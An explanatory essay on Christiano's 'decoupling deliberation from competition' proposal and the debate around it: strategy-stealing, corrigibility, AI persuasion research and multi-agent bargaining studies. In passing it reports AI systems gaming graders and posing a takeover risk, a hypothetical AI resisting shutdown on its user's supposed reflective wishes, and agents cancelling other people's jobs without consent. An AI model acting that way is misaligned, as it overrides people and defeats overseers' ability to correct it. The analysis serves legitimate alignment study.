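# Decoupling deliberation from competition: Paul Christiano's proposal and the debate over it

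## What does the proposal say, and why not simply pause?

"Decoupling deliberation from competition" is an essay by Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He published it in May 2021 on his alignment blog and on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field post their work and criticise each other's. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast later that year as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had completed a doctorate in learning theory and gone on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The main argument takes up little more than a page. Christiano headed the longer appendix "a bunch of random thoughts", and much of the later debate concerns that appendix and his exchange in the comments with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written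 about these problems for years.

The essay is about how humanity forms its preferences. Christiano expects competition to speed up and grow more complex over the next hundred years, as AI systems replace people and begin to compete on their behalf. He fears that this will disrupt people's own thinking and lead them to outcomes they never intended.

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean finding out what we want and what is true. It includes thinking privately, learning about the world, talking and settling disagreements with other people, and looking for better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. Some activities, especially persuasion, belong to both.

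Competition and deliberation each change the people engaged in them. Those who must compete become the kind of people and communities that can win. They delegate to the first AI available, because a rival who waits less will get ahead of them, and they adopt the ideologies that spread best. A party that adopts a slogan because it wins votes may find twenty years later that its members believe it. People who deliberate have a better chance of becoming who they want to be. They can wait to delegate until they trust an AI's judgement more than their own, and they can hold a view because they find it convincing.

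Where the first pattern holds, deliberation and competition are coupled, meaning that whatever wins the competition determines what people, or their successors, end up valuing. Decoupling them means keeping the result of deliberation from depending on the competition around it. Christiano does not want to abolish competition, and he worries about losing the check it places on bad reasoning.

### Alice and Bob

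Christiano works through the options with two characters, Alice and Bob, who are rivals and also disagree about what matters. They can stand for people, firms or states.

Alice and Bob could stop competing while they talk. Christiano calls such a pause "a tall order" because a military truce would not be enough. If Alice keeps building factories during the talks, she will come out of them stronger, and Bob, expecting this, has a reason to build factories too. The agreement would therefore have to halt any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage, which seems to include most economic development. Christiano does not dismiss the idea, but he considers it uncertain and distant enough that people will probably want a stop-gap in the meantime.

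Alice and Bob could also compete now and deliberate after the competition ends, perhaps leaving the deliberation to their descendants. This needs no agreement or new technology, and people already do something similar, as when a businessman plans to make his fortune first and decide later what to do with it. But by the time Alice deliberates, she will have spent decades fighting Bob, and the fight will have shaped her habits, her loyalties and some of her conclusions. This approach therefore only partly decouples deliberation from competition.

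With aligned AI, Alice and Bob could instead each hand the competition to AI systems that earn money, fight wars if necessary, and keep their owners safe. These systems would gather flexible influence, meaning resources and power that Alice and Bob can decide how to use later. Once Alice knows what she wants, she can instruct her AI to act on it. The plan depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that AI working for people can gain as much flexible influence as AI working against them. Eventually, Alice's own efforts would add so little to her AI's that she could ignore the competition without losing anything and spend her time deliberating.

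Under this proposal, pausing is a special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts. The general case requires less willingness to cooperate from Alice and Bob, but much more capable AI systems. These systems must be able to protect their owners and isolate them from the effects of outside events. Alice must also still own what her AI has won when she is ready to use it. In the comments, Christiano says he typically pictures decoupling as a world with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone.

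One commenter doubted that the isolation could last. Competition tends to spread into new areas and get stranger, partly because each side gains by acting in ways the other has not thought of. In a strange enough situation, Alice may have no settled intention for her AI to carry out. The AI must then ask her, and to answer she has to do the kind of thinking that the arrangement was supposed to keep out of the competition. The commenter imagined that people in her position would soon be overwhelmed unless something put fairly strong limits on the competition. This is a strong objection to a clean separation but a weaker one to a partial separation, since an AI with a standing instruction to keep Alice safe and her options open could do useful work for a long time without learning her views on the good life.

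### Why alignment is only one step

Alice's plan works only if her AI tries to do what she wants it to do. Christiano calls this intent alignment. The definition doesn't require the AI to be good at the task or its operator's wishes to be wise.

AI without this property would produce what Christiano describes as a severe coupling of deliberation and competition. Suppose the most competitive AI systems seek influence for themselves. If Alice declines to build them, Bob may build them and beat her. If she does build them, they may beat Bob, but in the long run they also compete with her. Either way, the goals that highly competent AI systems typically pursue would determine the future. Those goals would have come with the designs that happened to win, and nobody would have chosen them on reflection.

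This is why Christiano calls intent alignment one step towards a broader goal. He observes that discussions of alignment often drift towards what humans really want, or what to do when their desires conflict. He regards these questions as important and difficult, and claims only that the answers should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. Intent alignment helps to separate the question of what humanity ought to do, given uncertainty and disagreement, from the question of which AI design makes the most money, because it leaves the first question to people. It does not guarantee that they will handle it well, and people with perfectly obedient AI systems could still use them to manipulate one another's opinions.

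### The long reflection

Philosophers had already proposed that humanity should take its time. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), divides the future into phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then enters the long reflection, a period for working out what is of value before anyone takes bold steps that might be irreversible, such as settling space or re-engineering human biology. Humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. On how long the reflection should last, the economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)" and a suggestion of perhaps a million years from the philosopher William MacAskill, who does not think time is especially scarce.

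Christiano shares the aim, but whereas Ord and MacAskill picture the world staying more or less unchanged while people deliberate, he expects explosive economic growth. He also expects something close to technological maturity (the state in which nearly everything that can be developed has been) within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner. Meanwhile, many of the people alive today would go on living lives they could recognise. They would accept some of technology's benefits, such as an end to hunger and sickness, and keep their distance from what they could not understand.

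The slowness is deliberate, because he thinks that being able to make a human being much smarter is no reason to do it soon. The kinds of moral change that people know and trust come from many people thinking and talking together, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations. He would keep that process going and draw on moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology at every stage. He thinks people should go slowly because "we still have a job to do." He does not claim that this is the most enjoyable way to live, and he accepts that the best life may involve incomprehensible changes to the mind.

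He also calls such a community the main thread of the human story, the one that determines the future and eventually expands to fill the universe, rather than a sideshow while AI systems do the important things elsewhere. He thinks people may one day hand everything over to AI, perhaps to a system that merely works out what humans would have wanted. But he expects this to happen only when such systems no longer seem crazy, many years after the handover first becomes possible.

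It is less clear how long the slow thread would have. A commenter pointed out that efficient competition favours sending out spacecraft as fast as possible to claim distant stars before anyone else does, and that some of the travellers would end up too far apart ever to talk again. Biological humans think so slowly that the ships might well leave before they had finished deliberating. Christiano replied that he had been imagining ten years or more, maybe up to a generation, and conceded that this "might just not be realistic". He thought each year of delay would lose only about a billionth of the total value. The main loss falls on whoever delays while others do not. His best guess, which he did not think especially likely, was that people would quickly reach agreements to protect the slow from a huge competitive loss, and the slow would then take years or decades to make up their minds.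 He also expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space. The plan would therefore rely on a good deal of agreement, although it began as a stop-gap for people who could not agree to pause.

### Hanson's objection

Later in 2021 Hanson called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He was writing about Ord and MacAskill and did not discuss decoupling, but his arguments are a fair test of whether Christiano's version is any more feasible.

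One of them concerns how much power it would take to prevent irreversible change. Ord is wary of world government and guesses that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would be enough for existential security. Hanson replies that preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic means preventing a few exceptional events, whereas irreversible change happens all the time. Countless small choices, correlated across people and over the years, add up within a few decades to changes so broad and deep that nobody could reverse them except at enormous cost. The spread of the car would be an example. An authority that prevented such changes for centuries would have to intrude on ordinary life everywhere, and Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a world government.

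He also argues that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who wonders why a humanity capable of ten thousand years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

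Defenders of the long reflection answered that even an endless one would be better than extinction, or than letting economic pressure reshape human values without limit. They added that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little, so people may be better suited to a static world than Hanson supposes. These replies address whether the result would be bearable, but they do not address Hanson's point about the authority it would require. Hanson does accept that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

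The argument about world government, in its simplest form, does not apply to decoupling, because AI systems carry on the competition and nobody has to forbid ordinary change. The argument about endlessness is also much weaker. Alice can instruct her AI when she is ready, whatever Bob thinks, so there is no single regime that a minority could prolong by veto. She may come to like her sheltered life and never decide anything, but then the loss is limited to her share.

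Hanson's account of how change accumulates is harder to avoid. The changes he describes would continue around Alice, much faster than today, and a plan that allows them has to explain why none would affect her. The early agreements that Christiano hopes for would also need someone to enforce them. Protecting people's shares is a smaller task than freezing the world and closer to what courts already do, but the enforcer would still have to bind parties whose AI systems were far more advanced than everyone else's.

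### Winners and losers

Christiano does not expect any of this to be "a politically clean project". A pause changes the balance of power because it lowers the value of AI or military capabilities, so those who have the most of them lose the most.

Laboratories now trying to slow the contest for their own reasons face a version of this problem. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they named no first limit and nobody to check compliance, and that they said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Kaplan (2026) replied for its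 rival Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offering to collaborate but finding drawbacks in the suggested measure, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that a cap on this score would encourage laboratories to get more out of a later stage of training that the score does not capture.

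Decoupling would also leave some people worse off. Many ways of achieving it would restrict some kinds of persuasion, such as buying advertisements or shouting people down. This would hurt people who can afford advertising and people whose positions sound best in a shouting match, and they may use these advantages to prevent the change while they still can. Other people benefit from coupling itself. Someone who wants something from Earth to spread through the universe, and does not much mind what, has no reason to protect human deliberation from the forces that favour whatever spreads fastest.

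Christiano also foresees conflict between those who prefer pausing and those who prefer decoupling, and among supporters of different forms of decoupling. He does not say who would take which side. Plausibly, those who are behind in AI would push for a pause, while the leaders would prefer decoupling because it lets them keep their lead.

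## Can AI systems win power for people without favouring some values over others?

Alice can safely take her time to think only if her AI keeps pace with AI systems that don't have to wait for anyone. Christiano set out what this requires in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), two years before he proposed decoupling. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people who control similar resources must have an analogous strategy that gives them about as much flexible influence.

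The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. The argument works because both players can make the same moves to the same effect. Christiano assumes that something similar holds between people and AI systems with other goals.

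### The symmetry argument

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, whose argument Christiano builds on, divides the people into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI, none of the 100 players can expect to do better than the others. Each therefore expects 1% of the influence, and people together expect 99%.

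Alice's AI can do this without watching its rival, as long as it is as good at finding plans. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips (the usual example of an arbitrary goal) will first acquire land, money and technology, and Alice's AI can acquire the same things for her. Some strategies depend on having allies, as when people prefer to trade with those who share their values. A majority can copy these strategies from a minority, but not vice versa.

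Taylor proved her results for a narrow class of games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. In the real world the total can change, because a war can destroy what the parties are fighting over. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption of a fixed total could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on while looking for the exceptions. Most readers who gave an opinion were more doubtful. Of the 23 who estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation, only four put it above one half.

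### People who spend and AI that saves

People want other things besides influence over the distant future, such as holidays, and hospitals for people alive now. Suppose the AI has 1% of resources and invests all of it in shaping the future, while people invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of the influence is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. This is about nine times its share of resources, even though it is no smarter than the people it competes with.

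The result depends heavily on the AI's initial share of resources. If it started with 10%, it would face an investment of 9 from people and end up with 10/19, more than half.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. People who care less about the long run get less influence over it, and the symmetry argument then applies to whatever they set aside. The majority might also recover some of the loss, for instance by taxing savers. But the calculation treats the spending as a single decision. If people kept drawing on the fund every year while the AI reinvested everything, the AI's share would keep rising.

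Wei Dai thought even the one-time version was "too glib", because people might conclude after reflecting that they should have cared much more about the long run, and by then they would have lost much of what they now wanted. Christiano shared the worry about people who neglect the long-term future. He particularly feared that some would sign over what they owned to an AI that did not share their goals, because the choice looked sensible at the time.

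### Where copying breaks down

Christiano thinks the most important failure is misalignment. If every sufficiently intelligent AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips and no one else. He is not confident that people will avoid this kind of failure. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he thought the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, decoupling could fail at its first condition before anyone can try the rest.

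The vulnerability of human bodies is another weakness for an AI that serves people. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on, and Alice's AI cannot make the same threat in return. Alice's AI also needs her alive because "do what Alice wants" is a simple goal only while she is there to ask. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so the AI serving Alice could instead have the advantage. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and come back later. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate it.

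A minority can also use threats to gain more than its share. Suppose 99% of the agents in the world hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority cannot copy this threat, because it already has nearly everything and would be threatening to destroy its own share. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. Such threats undermine the symmetry argument's basic assumption that no player can shrink the total.

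People may also find it harder to work together than AI systems with explicit goals, which could write down a compromise between those goals and pursue it as one coalition. People who do not yet know what they want cannot write such a compromise, so they might fail to form the 99 equally efficient groups that Taylor's argument needs. Christiano expects workable substitutes. People could pool their resources, divide the proceeds, and each decide later what to do with their share. They could also hold a lottery for control and bargain before the draw over how the winner will behave. Both arrangements are easier among people who trust each other to be decent if they win, and Alice and Bob may lack that trust.

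Institutions could come to serve goals of their own. If organisations that pursue easily measured goals are easier to build, they will have an advantage over those with subtler aims. Christiano considered this a smaller danger than misaligned AI, partly because a company of 10,000 people gets most of its strength from its employees and shareholders and passes most of its influence back to them as wages and dividends. Advanced AI weakens this argument, because a company run by AI might still pay its shareholders but would have no employees. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment", that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to take part, and that AI could remove that need without any system seizing power.

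Christiano's general answer to these failures is that a large majority does not have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. This works if the majority can act together, but decoupling is meant for people who have not managed to agree on a pause.

### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Dai's main objection, in the comments under the 2019 essay, is that even without threats or bad luck, Alice will make many mistakes in pursuing her own goals that an ideal strategist would avoid. She may not see the value of a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes decades to develop. Christiano wants her AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps her informed and in control and lets her correct it or switch it off. Such an AI will respect her mistakes, while an unaligned AI has no user whose mistakes it must respect. Dai compared Alice to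 someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. She can see that her opponent is taking better positions, but she can do nothing about it unless she hands every move to an AI of her own that plays simply to win.

Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong sort of instruction in mind. Alice tells her AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable. He also said that the AI serves her preferences-on-reflection, meaning roughly what she would want after thinking the matter through, rather than what she would say today. If Alice understands that her rivals may be gathering more useful resources than she is, she will want her AI to gather those resources too. The AI can do so without explaining every move to her. One natural plan would be to get into a good position and ask her later what to do with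 it.

This answers the chess example, but it relies heavily on the AI's idea of what Alice would think. Another commenter pointed out that people who have reflected will disagree with their present selves about many things, since that is the purpose of reflecting. An AI that serves the views Alice would hold after reflection may therefore displease her now. As an example, Dai said that if the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that Alice would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist when she tries to turn it off.

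Christiano said it might be wise to make AI systems accept correction in all cases, even where people would on reflection prefer otherwise. This would protect Alice from an AI that misunderstood her, but the AI would also have to defer to her when she was wrong, which was Dai's original complaint. Christiano accepted that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has a clear definition of the right thing, and that this was the main way the plan would fail. He then left the discussion for lack of time, before they had settled how an AI would learn which process of reflection to trust, or whether it could respect a user's control without falling behind.

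The dispute matters especially for decoupling because an AI that acts on a forecast of Alice's conclusions is doing some of her deliberation for her, during the competition and under pressure to win. If it asks her instead, she will have to keep making decisions about the strange new conflicts that a commenter on the 2021 essay described. A standing instruction to gather influence gives little guidance when gaining it would do moral harm. Dai's example was a strategy that gains resources by running computations that suffer. Alice's AI must guess how much she would mind, interrupt her, or give up the advantage.

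### Values that want only to grow

An owner's values could be a handicap even if her AI obeyed her perfectly. In a July 2025 talk on the problem in San Francisco, a philosopher began by separating labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Nobody expects the children to be good at guarding. Decoupling relies on the same separation. People will eventually be unable to compete as workers, but their values might still compete if AI systems do the work.

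He then distinguished two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides pay for weapons that neither would want if the other had none. In a race to settle space, everyone might use up most of the resources they were racing for. Everyone would prefer to slow down, so a credible agreement would solve the problem, and better technology may make such agreements easier.

No such agreement is possible with what he called locusts, agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose that burning up an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker would sign a treaty against this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. A locust wants only the speed, so it would gain nothing from the treaty. Alice cannot copy the locust without destroying what she was competing for. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel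 and on whether it is easier to defend a region than to attack it. He did not consider these questions settled.

The obvious remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, perhaps by limiting military build-up, reproduction or space settlement. The speaker thought the best futures would need a good deal of this control, but he was frightened by how badly it could go. It would also require some of the authority that Hanson expected the long reflection to need, though for a narrower purpose.

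Another writer argued in 2022 that competition could favour some values even without locusts. Powerful AI systems will keep redesigning themselves and building successors. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check each new design and reject those it cannot verify, so it expands later than an agent that accepts any powerful successor and can skip the check. Alice's AI is one of the more careful agents, because it must remain loyal to her through a long series of redesigns.

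The writer thought it more than 30% likely that competition would shape values indefinitely. In that case, plans for AI to expand as fast as its rivals and later hand the proceeds to people would fail. But agents that copy themselves faithfully have more descendants like themselves, so competition might favour a moderate degree of care, which would still be less than Alice needs. The writer guessed that recklessness is most advantageous where there are plenty of unclaimed resources and new kinds of technology, and stability where everything already has an owner. If so, Alice would be most at risk during the explosive growth that Christiano expects, which is also when she is supposed to start deliberating. The evidence is mostly historical analogy, such as countries whose colonies broke away and became influential. Software is much easier to copy exactly than a colonist is, though it is also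 much easier to alter.

### Agents that bargain for people

In experiments, AI agents have begun to compete on people's behalf over prices and appointments, but not yet over power. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let its AI model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. The agents then haggled without consulting their owners, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

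The company also held two runs in which it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For items that sold at least twice across the experiment, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

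The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who has handed the competition over to an AI so they can think about other things would probably be even slower to notice.

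*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar disadvantage in a larger simulation, in which nine models bargained over real cars, houses and electronic devices at five levels of buyer's budget. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and larger models did better across six sizes of one model family. Buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more than buyers with strong ones. That difference is small in a single purchase, but an investor who lost 2% of their money each time they reinvested it would lose about half after 34 rounds. Some agents also exceeded their budgets or sold below cost.

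AI agents can differ in bargaining style as well as ability. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the weakest tier of models accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of agreed deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best. But how the two sides split the gains depended more on which company had made the model than on its ability, with some model families tending to favour the buyer and others the seller. Two people with equally capable agents could therefore end up with different shares because of a difference in bargaining style that neither of them chose.

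Better agents can benefit people who don't use them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied bargaining games in which some people could delegate to an AI. People in these games who did not use the AI still gained 21.6% more than people in games without AI, and on average did better than those who used it. The AI delegates raised the quality of trades for everyone, including trades that people proposed by hand. This is encouraging for trade, where both sides can gain, but less relevant to a struggle for control, where one side gains at the other's expense.

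None of these tests included an unaligned AI trying to gain power, and an organiser or a program enforced the rules in all of them. But they suggest that the result will depend less on what Alice values than on which model she can afford. If every group had equally good AI, this would not favour any particular values. In practice, the values of rich countries and of the companies that build the models would have an advantage.

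Taylor's groups must also avoid getting in each other's way. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for one resource. Either a single agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent, which could message the others. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Separate agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, and a single agent achieved 64%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

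Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, while agents from two other model families did so an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, which is a small example of scruples being a disadvantage.

Many of the failures were easy to repair. When groups were arranging a shared order or booking, the agent that finalised it had often not yet received a message that another person's agent had already sent. Paliskara and colleagues added a rule that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 runs with this rule, the agents honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% without it. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single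 agent's 84.3%. But these repairs require somebody who owns the platform or can write instructions that all the agents will follow, and rivals like Alice and Bob may have no such person. Several unaligned AI systems with different goals would have the same difficulty, so the advantage would go to whichever side could act as a single agent.

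## Can people reason together while their AI systems compete?

Even if Alice's AI wins her a fair share of power, she still has to decide what to do with it, and she will not do that well alone. Other people know things she doesn't. Someone who takes a view seriously can usually make a better case for it than she could herself, and hearing that case is part of judging the view. She and Bob also have disagreements that they can settle only by talking. Christiano adds that contact with other people helps us stay sane.

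Bob can also use the same conversations to manipulate her. He can filter what he tells her, mislead her without quite lying, or play on her fears. In a larger group, he can also bend the group's rules or take more than his share of its attention. Persuasion is therefore partly deliberation and partly competition, and Christiano doesn't fully expect anyone to separate the two. He writes that he wishes "we had a better story about how to deliberate well" despite this.

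### A reason to race

Alice and Bob have left the factories and armies to machines, but they still race to improve their own minds, because whoever is smarter can more easily manipulate the other. Alice may want to improve her mind slowly, but if Bob gets ahead, he can talk her into agreeing with him. So both have a reason to hurry, perhaps by handing their thinking to an AI they do not yet trust.

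Intent alignment does not protect people's deliberation from competition. A commenter pointed out that if an AI does whatever its operator intends, competitors can gain by changing what the operator intends. If Bob cannot beat Alice's AI, he may find it much easier to persuade Alice. If he succeeds, everything the AI has won for her will serve his cause, and nothing will signal a problem, because the AI is still doing what she wants.

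Persuasion can also favour some values even when nobody cheats and everyone has equally good AI. Suppose Bob's view is simple and flatters the people who hold it, while Alice's takes an afternoon to explain and asks people to give something up. Alice can copy everything Bob's campaign does and still lose followers to him. The strategy-stealing assumption is weak here because the same move works better for some values than for others. The size of this bias is hard to estimate. A view may spread because it is attractive or because it is right, and we can't tell which from the number of people it wins over.

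### How persuasive is AI now?

The best evidence comes from two December 2025 studies, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with people in Britain. The study included nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025).

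Beckwith reports in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that post-training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. The largest model had taken about ten thousand times as much computing to train as the smallest. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the instructions given to the model raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual did much less. With the right tuning, small, widely available models persuaded as well as the biggest commercial ones.

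At AI's current level of ability, Bob would gain less than Christiano feared from racing to build a smarter AI, which is good for Alice. But almost anyone can afford a persuasive AI, so a ban would be hard to enforce.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. This is probably because a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, denied in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies work better than truths.

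The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, consisted of four randomised experiments, three on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side. More than 2,000 people took part in the American election experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

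The Massachusetts question divided people less along party lines, and support among sceptics on that question rose by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost. Effects across the study were much larger than research on political advertising usually finds, and about a third of the change lasted more than a month. Alice's question about what to do with her share of the future looks more like the Massachusetts one. She has no party to tell her the answer, so a persuader may find it easier to change her mind.

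The setting was artificial. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Science Media Centre Spain notes that they had volunteered. Unlike Alice, they had no AI to check the model's claims. They also did not have to deal with the model for years, as she might.

So far, there is little evidence that AI can find the one argument that works on a particular person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

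In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge and spread more falsehoods for one side than for the other, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. Two campaigns that both mean to be honest could therefore mislead people to different degrees.

AI can also improve a conversation without steering it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive political conversation had an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The person could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and defend their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. That is close to ideal for rivals who need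 to keep talking, although the trial doesn't show that the participants learned anything from each other.

Other tools are designed to find agreement in large groups. On Polis, an online platform, people write opinions and vote on each other's, and an algorithm picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Newer systems use language models to write such statements and predict how each person would rate them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that these tools can help a public discover common ground, but that letting them make binding decisions would be dangerous. It argues that a public has no single will for a machine to measure, and that each tool depends on its own assumptions about what makes a statement representative.

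One pair of developers limits AI's role more strictly. In the discussion tool they are building, people supply all the arguments, while AI only points out where a discussion needs attention, flags reasoning that isn't aimed at the truth, and introduces people who might make progress together.

### Could Alice's AI keep manipulation out?

Christiano and Dai argued about this in 2021, in the comments on a story Christiano wrote about how AI might go wrong. In the story, AI still protects most people from hostile persuasion. Dai asked how it could do this unless people retreated into a bubble with a few trusted humans and machines.

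Christiano thought attackers would have as much trouble forcing words in front of him as they now have shooting him. He would ignore strangers. Automated systems would read most messages first and tell him what effect the sender wanted. People who wanted his attention would put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so that even a failed attack would cost them something. The people easiest to manipulate might drop out of the contest for a while and return later with the help of states that cared about them. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought it did not seem especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

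Dai then described an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts spreading it. Every message looks like ordinary conversation. A filter could compare each message with what the attacker would say if no one had tampered with him, but it might also flag honest people who had changed their minds. Dai imagined his own AI warning him that if he expressed a new opinion, Christiano's AI would treat it as suspicious and might block him. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of mind the filters could predict.

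Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effect on the reader. If Bob's AI can predict that a message will lead Alice into error, an equally capable AI on her side can predict it too. In his example, X is the judgement Alice would reach by an ideal process of deliberation, X′ is the judgement she actually reaches, and X″ is her AI's best guess at X after seeing X′. Suppose X is the share of her wealth she should give to some cause, and Bob's message adds ten percentage points to X′ whether or not the cause deserves it. If her AI knows this, it can subtract the ten points. More generally, when her AI knows everything Bob knows, he cannot predict which way his message will shift X″, because the AI would already have corrected for any shift he could foresee.

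Christiano listed three complications: nobody has defined the ideal process, an AI that defers to Alice does more than treat her opinion as evidence, and Bob may know things about other people that Alice's AI doesn't.

The last of these matters most for Dai's attacker. Suppose Bob's AI drafts twenty replies that a sincere person might write, and sends the one that moves Alice furthest towards its conclusion. Her AI sees only that one. After a few exchanges it may notice that every reply pushes in the same direction, but so would the replies of a sincere person with a good argument. To tell the difference, it would need to see the nineteen unsent drafts. Christiano thought this could happen mainly when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and Alice and her AI don't, but learning such things is one of the main reasons to talk to other people.

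The experiments fit both sides of this exchange. PsyPost reports that persuasion fell by more than half when the *Nature* researchers stopped their models from using facts and evidence. An AI on Alice's side could check many of those facts. But it would help much less against Dai's attacker, whose false claim is philosophical, unless it could tell good philosophical reasoning from bad.

Christiano's other answer was that people in the story would put off moral deliberation until the period of rapid change ended, and their AI could meanwhile refuse to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. That would protect them, but it brings the plan closer to competing first and deliberating afterwards. He also wondered whether people would wait, since they might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI not to protect them from it. This worried him more than whether communities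 could later learn to trust each other again.

### Deliberating apart

Another commenter on the decoupling essay asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or the AI acting for him, was deliberating in good faith. The commenter thought that small groups whose members trust each other could go on reasoning, but that nobody outside would believe their conclusions. Christiano agreed that people can still compete through talking even if they have decoupled everything else.

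He suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They could still trade and interact in other ways, but they could not really learn from each other. Alice's community would lose its best critics, and a mistake all its members shared could go unnoticed for decades.

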